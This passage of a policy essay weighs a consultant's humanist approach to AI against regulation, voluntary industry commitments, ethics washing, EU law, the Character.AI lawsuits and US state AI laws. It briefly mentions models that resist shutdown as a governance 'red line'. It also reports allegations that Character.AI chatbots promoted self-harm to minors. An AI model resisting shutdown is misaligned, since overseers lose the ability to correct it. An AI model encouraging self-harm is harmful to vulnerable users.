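The humanism that O'Neill calls "not a political agenda" starts with "the simple agreement that humanity is important". The argument about human nature does little to weaken that agreement, because people can respect human life without believing that human nature is fixed or sharing a theory of flourishing. Tarnoff and Weigel, who worry about warehouse workers, would presumably agree that humanity is important.

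The call to humanise technology wins wide agreement because it settles so little. A supermarket chain, for example, might buy software to fill shifts at short notice. Shoppers would find more tills open, shareholders would earn more, and cashiers would lose their evenings. Everyone in the boardroom could agree that the cashiers' lives are worth respecting, but that wouldn't settle whether a cashier may turn down a shift, which is a question about power.

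O'Neill goes further than this minimal standard. "Humans crave meaning. We just do," she writes in KO Insights' *10 fundamental insights about the tech-driven future for humanity*, and on the podcast Keen On America she argued that the quest for meaning is what makes people human. This is a substantive view of human nature, so Sacasas's objection does apply here. One cashier may want absorbing work, while another wants an undemanding job that ends at five so that she can get to choir practice. A manager who redesigns both jobs to be more meaningful favours the first cashier's preference over the second's. Tarnoff and Weigel worried about designers telling people how to live, and here the employer would be doing so.

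The charge of depoliticising only partly fits O'Neill. In KO Insights' *Why "Avoiding Politics" in Professional Settings Is a Misguided Request*, she argues that companies asking for "politics-free" discussion are often unknowingly asking to ignore accessibility, equity and wellbeing. She also supports regulation. So her line about political agendas describes where humanism begins and isn't meant as a reason to keep quiet. But she tells companies to care about these matters because they affect the company's success, and her guidance on weighing them is for its leaders.

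O'Neill shares many of Tarnoff and Weigel's observations. On Keen On America, she said that technology almost always serves a business objective. She wants to bring that objective closer to what people need, whereas Tarnoff and Weigel don't want companies to make that decision.

Humanist language can also be used to make the more radical demand. *The Copenhagen Letter*, a 2017 manifesto, calls on everyone who shapes technology "to put humans before business" and says democratic institutions should govern technology. Tarnoff and Weigel's criticism therefore doesn't apply to every appeal to humanity. It applies better to O'Neill's, which promises gains for both business and humans and leaves the company in charge when the two conflict. The review team she recommends could halt a harmful AI system, but the company would appoint the team. Ericson and colleagues would give the people affected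 by a system the power to halt it.

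## Whether better business decisions can stand in for regulation

O'Neill has backed AI regulation several times since 2025 and does not argue that better business decisions can replace it. She has written much more, though, about what companies should do than about what the law should require.

### O'Neill's record on the law

In March 2025 O'Neill defended regulation against an industry that mostly dislikes it, according to IT Brew's *AI regulation is important, expert says, despite industry resistance*. The article only paraphrases her on this point. Its direct quotes are about internal governance and ethical acceleration, her rule for how fast companies should move. She said companies need to write their own risk-assessment frameworks and make them clear to staff. She also said they should act early because the data behind one algorithm can soon end up underneath a large language model,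 "and then there's just no pulling it back".

She went further that September in *UN Calls for AI Red Lines in Global Governance*, a KO Insights post that ends with a link to her firm's advisory services. The journalist Maria Ressa had asked the UN General Assembly for "red lines", limits that nobody developing or using AI should cross. O'Neill called bias and disclosure "speed bumps" compared with the "cliff edge" of autonomous weapons, self-replicating systems and models that resist shutdown. She wrote that the UN is a good place for ambition, but "teeth come from member states and regional regulators". She recommended the European Union's risk-based regime as a template for monitoring markets, checking that products meet the rules and penalising firms. These are structural remedies, but she spends about one sentence on their enforcement and doesn't say how large a penalty should be or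 who would inspect an army's weapons.

Her KO Insights post *The Anthropic Test* has a similar balance. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with the company and labelled it a "supply chain risk". O'Neill argues that legality is only a minimum standard, because the law sets out what a company may do, not what it should do. She gives leaders five steps: choose three to five uses to refuse, work out who each use would harm, publish the refusals, write them into contracts and products, and rehearse what to do when a powerful customer objects. She then mentions that her advisory practice does this work.

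Gabriela Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, uses the same dispute to argue for public institutions that can oversee AI. Her argument addresses the underlying problem more directly, because a law against using AI for mass surveillance would protect Americans whichever supplier the Pentagon chose, while Anthropic's refusal covers only Anthropic's models.

O'Neill came closest to discussing institutions in mid-2026, when Bill Gates complained that there was no plan for the arrival of AI. Gates proposed national bodies with authority across government agencies, an international organisation, a category of work reserved for humans, and a tax on robots and AI use. In KO Insights' *There Is No AI Plan Because Nobody Wants to Be Wrong*, O'Neill blames the missing plan on a habit of waiting for better evidence. Her counterexample is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries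 agreed to halve production of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the damage. The treaty let countries tighten the timetable later without ratifying it again. They did so six times and ended with a full phase-out.

She thinks companies should copy this "adjustment provision" by committing to a direction, naming who can change the schedule, and deciding in advance which findings would make them reconsider. In her sample wording, a company moving customer triage to an AI-assisted model would reconsider if handling time failed to improve by 15% or if more staff left. Neither trigger would catch a system that ended calls quickly without solving callers' problems.

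The analogy also has an important weakness, because a company's adjustment provision binds nobody else and its own managers can abandon it. Montreal's adjustments bound every member country, so a chemical firm that cut production didn't just hand its sales to a competitor in another member country. O'Neill defends her approach as faster, since organisations can start "unilaterally" and now, while Gates's institutions don't exist yet.

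O'Neill supports structural remedies but describes them in little detail, while she gives companies checklists and sample sentences. Her work as a management consultant partly explains the difference, since consultants aren't expected to draft laws. But the lack of detail matters if a company can't solve the problem alone.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

O'Neill recognises that competition distorts what AI companies do and say. "Consciousness is not the threshold for responsibility," she argued in May 2026, according to PPC Land, meaning that a company is responsible for its chatbot's effects on people whether or not the chatbot could ever be conscious. She added that AI companies gain when users treat chatbots as human, and that a "market-share race" drives their increasingly dramatic claims. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities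 in September, O'Neill titled her response "AI warnings deserve attention. So do the incentives behind them."

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is harsher about such warnings. He accuses chief executives of misdirection for talking like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. He may be right, but an executive could also be sincere and unable to prevent the danger alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders who believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

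For example, two firms might sell competing AI products and each earn 10 if both keep their safeguards. If only one drops its safeguards, it launches sooner and earns 12, while its rival earns 6. If both drop them, each earns 8.

| What one firm earns | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps safeguards | 10 | 6 |
| Drops safeguards | 12 | 8 |
| Drops safeguards, with an expected penalty of 3 | 9 | 5 |

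Without a penalty, a firm earns 2 more by dropping the safeguards, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop them and earn 8 each, though both would rather have had 10. This can happen even if their managers are neither greedy nor confused. O'Neill's exercises could help the managers describe the problem accurately, but each firm would still earn more by dropping the safeguards.

An expected penalty of 3 makes keeping safeguards the better choice. A firm that drops them now gets 9, rather than the 10 it would get by keeping them, if its rival keeps them, and 5 rather than 6 if its rival doesn't. If a regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to be 30 to produce that expected penalty.

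The Pentagon dispute partly resembled this example. KO Insights notes that OpenAI reportedly accepted the terms Anthropic had turned down. Just Security urged the leading AI companies to reject the Pentagon's demand together, arguing that if rivals exploit one company's restraint, customers will learn that safety limits are negotiable. In the example, such an agreement would return both firms to 10, but each could still gain 2 by breaking it.

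In this case, though, the government was penalising the firm that kept its safeguards. A federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Structural remedies depend on what the state wants, and O'Neill is right that a company needs its own principles for when the state wants something bad.

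Her argument that careless companies lose staff and customers is also partly right. If dropping the safeguards would cost a firm 3 through such losses, the firm has the same reason to keep them as if it faced a fine of 3. Managers often don't count these losses, and a consultant who persuades them to may change their decision. On the podcast that TWiT summarised, O'Neill pointed to this kind of pressure from leaders and individuals who choose what to adopt and buy. I expect it to work best where buyers can see poor quality and switch easily, as a law firm can with an unreliable search tool.

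Companies also have to make decisions before legal requirements take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer that chooses software to screen job applicants before those duties apply still has to decide how carefully to test it.

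### What companies did with voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House ran something like a test of voluntary restraint by persuading 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

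The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The individual indicators are more relevant to O'Neill's advice that companies have a review team that can stop a launch. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. But only Google and Inflection published adequate evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, although all 16 signatories had promised the White House they would.

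These scores measure disclosure, so a company may have done more than it published, and some had good reasons for silence about security. But some of the scoring was generous. Companies that made no images or audio still got credit for the commitment to label such content when AI generates it, and Meta got the point for protecting children even though its encryption prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues also say there is little evidence yet on whether mandatory rules work better. Their study does show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept a public promise, even one made to the White House.

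### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when companies use talk of ethics to look responsible or to avoid binding rules. In an earlier interview, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the related charge that technology companies support some rules to head off bolder ones. She said self-regulation clearly doesn't work, and that OpenAI's calls for regulation always had a qualifier, such as a threshold that excluded the products it was already selling.

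The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), drawing on his work on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had many members from industry. His task was to help draft red lines, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

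The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies misuse ethics, but in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) she objects to critics who conclude that ethics itself is a distraction. She thinks they make the same mistake as the companies by treating ethics as a corporate tool. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of working out what is right and why that anyone can use, including to ask whether companies should be regulating themselves at all.

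Metzinger's experience supports both sides. Industry weakened the red lines, as the critics would expect. But the moral case against social scoring lasted longer than the guidelines, and the EU's AI Act later banned many forms of the practice.

None of these critics was writing about O'Neill. Her support for penalties and her attention to incentives are reasons not to accuse her of ethics washing. But even if she is sincere, a client could use her work for ethics washing. A company might book her for a keynote, put the photographs in its annual report and lobby against an AI bill the same week. Her checklist offers some protection, since a published refusal is harder to drop quietly. IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), from a human rights institute, argues that the test of a company's ethical language comes when a government demands something harmful. By that standard, Anthropic's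 refusal was more than talk, because the company lost government business over it.

### Human-centred language in binding law

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, gives the best reason not to dismiss humanist language as soft. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024), she says that people in international law and human rights increasingly use "human-centring" to mean the opposite of centring on corporations. In her view, most commercial AI is an extension of the company that provides it, so a phone's microphone is a way for that company to listen. Putting humans at the centre therefore means limiting what the company can do to them.

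She thinks recommendations and other soft law have proved inadequate, because people have found it extremely hard to challenge even terrible mistakes by automated systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is binding, and it gives people a right to a review when a company makes an entirely automated decision about them. Microsoft and Google threatened to leave the EU while it was preparing the law, but they largely complied rather than lose 450 million fairly wealthy customers. The EU could make it unprofitable for the two firms to drop the safeguards.

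The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is closer to O'Neill's advice. Regulators can't monitor every process in every company, so the act requires companies to assess the risks of their own services and lets the EU "check the work". InfoQ (2026) reports that Bryson takes a similar view of the AI Act. She calls it the most boring of the EU's digital laws because it mainly requires firms to follow decent software practice and prove that they have. A company that already used O'Neill's methods would have much of the paperwork ready. Unlike her advice, however, these requirements are binding, so a rival that skipped the work would be breaking the law.

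Bryson makes all this conditional on good enforcement and calls the EU's competence an "ongoing empirical experiment".

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Lawsuits against Character.AI, which let users talk to invented personalities, show what liability can do after a harm. The first well-known case began in October 2024, after the death of a Florida teenager. That December, families in Texas sued, alleging that the chatbots had promoted self-harm to minors. According to PPC Land, court documents described typing indicators, "um"s and programmed pauses that made the chatbots seem human. These design choices are the cues that O'Neill warns about.

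In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That same month, California approved a law requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective.

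The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban on minors, but they weren't the only pressure. By then the Federal Trade Commission had demanded safety information from seven chatbot companies, and state attorneys general had warned the industry about risks to children. Because Character.AI made its biggest change a year after the first lawsuit, while regulators were watching, it is hard to credit that change to better decision-making alone.

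Liability is also weaker than the example of the two firms suggests, because a penalty only deters a firm that expects to be around to pay it. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. A family with a new claim against the old company may find little left to collect.

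### The state AI laws

Three US states have passed AI laws that apply before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect on the same date will be the first in any state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

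The audits could fill the gap that Wang and colleagues found, since an auditor can check what a company does as well as what it publishes. The fines look weaker, because New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The fine alone would probably not deter a company that expected to gain much from skipping a safeguard.

Reporting duties may miss serious events too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also finds important limits in the EU's reporting duty.

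Much of what worries O'Neill and her critics falls outside these laws. California's framework requirement covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time doesn't meet that definition, and Character.AI was almost certainly too small for New York's law. The three laws also don't regulate ownership or how social media companies rank posts. They apply to the developers of advanced models, so a retailer that uses one on its help line can still decide whether callers can speak to a person.
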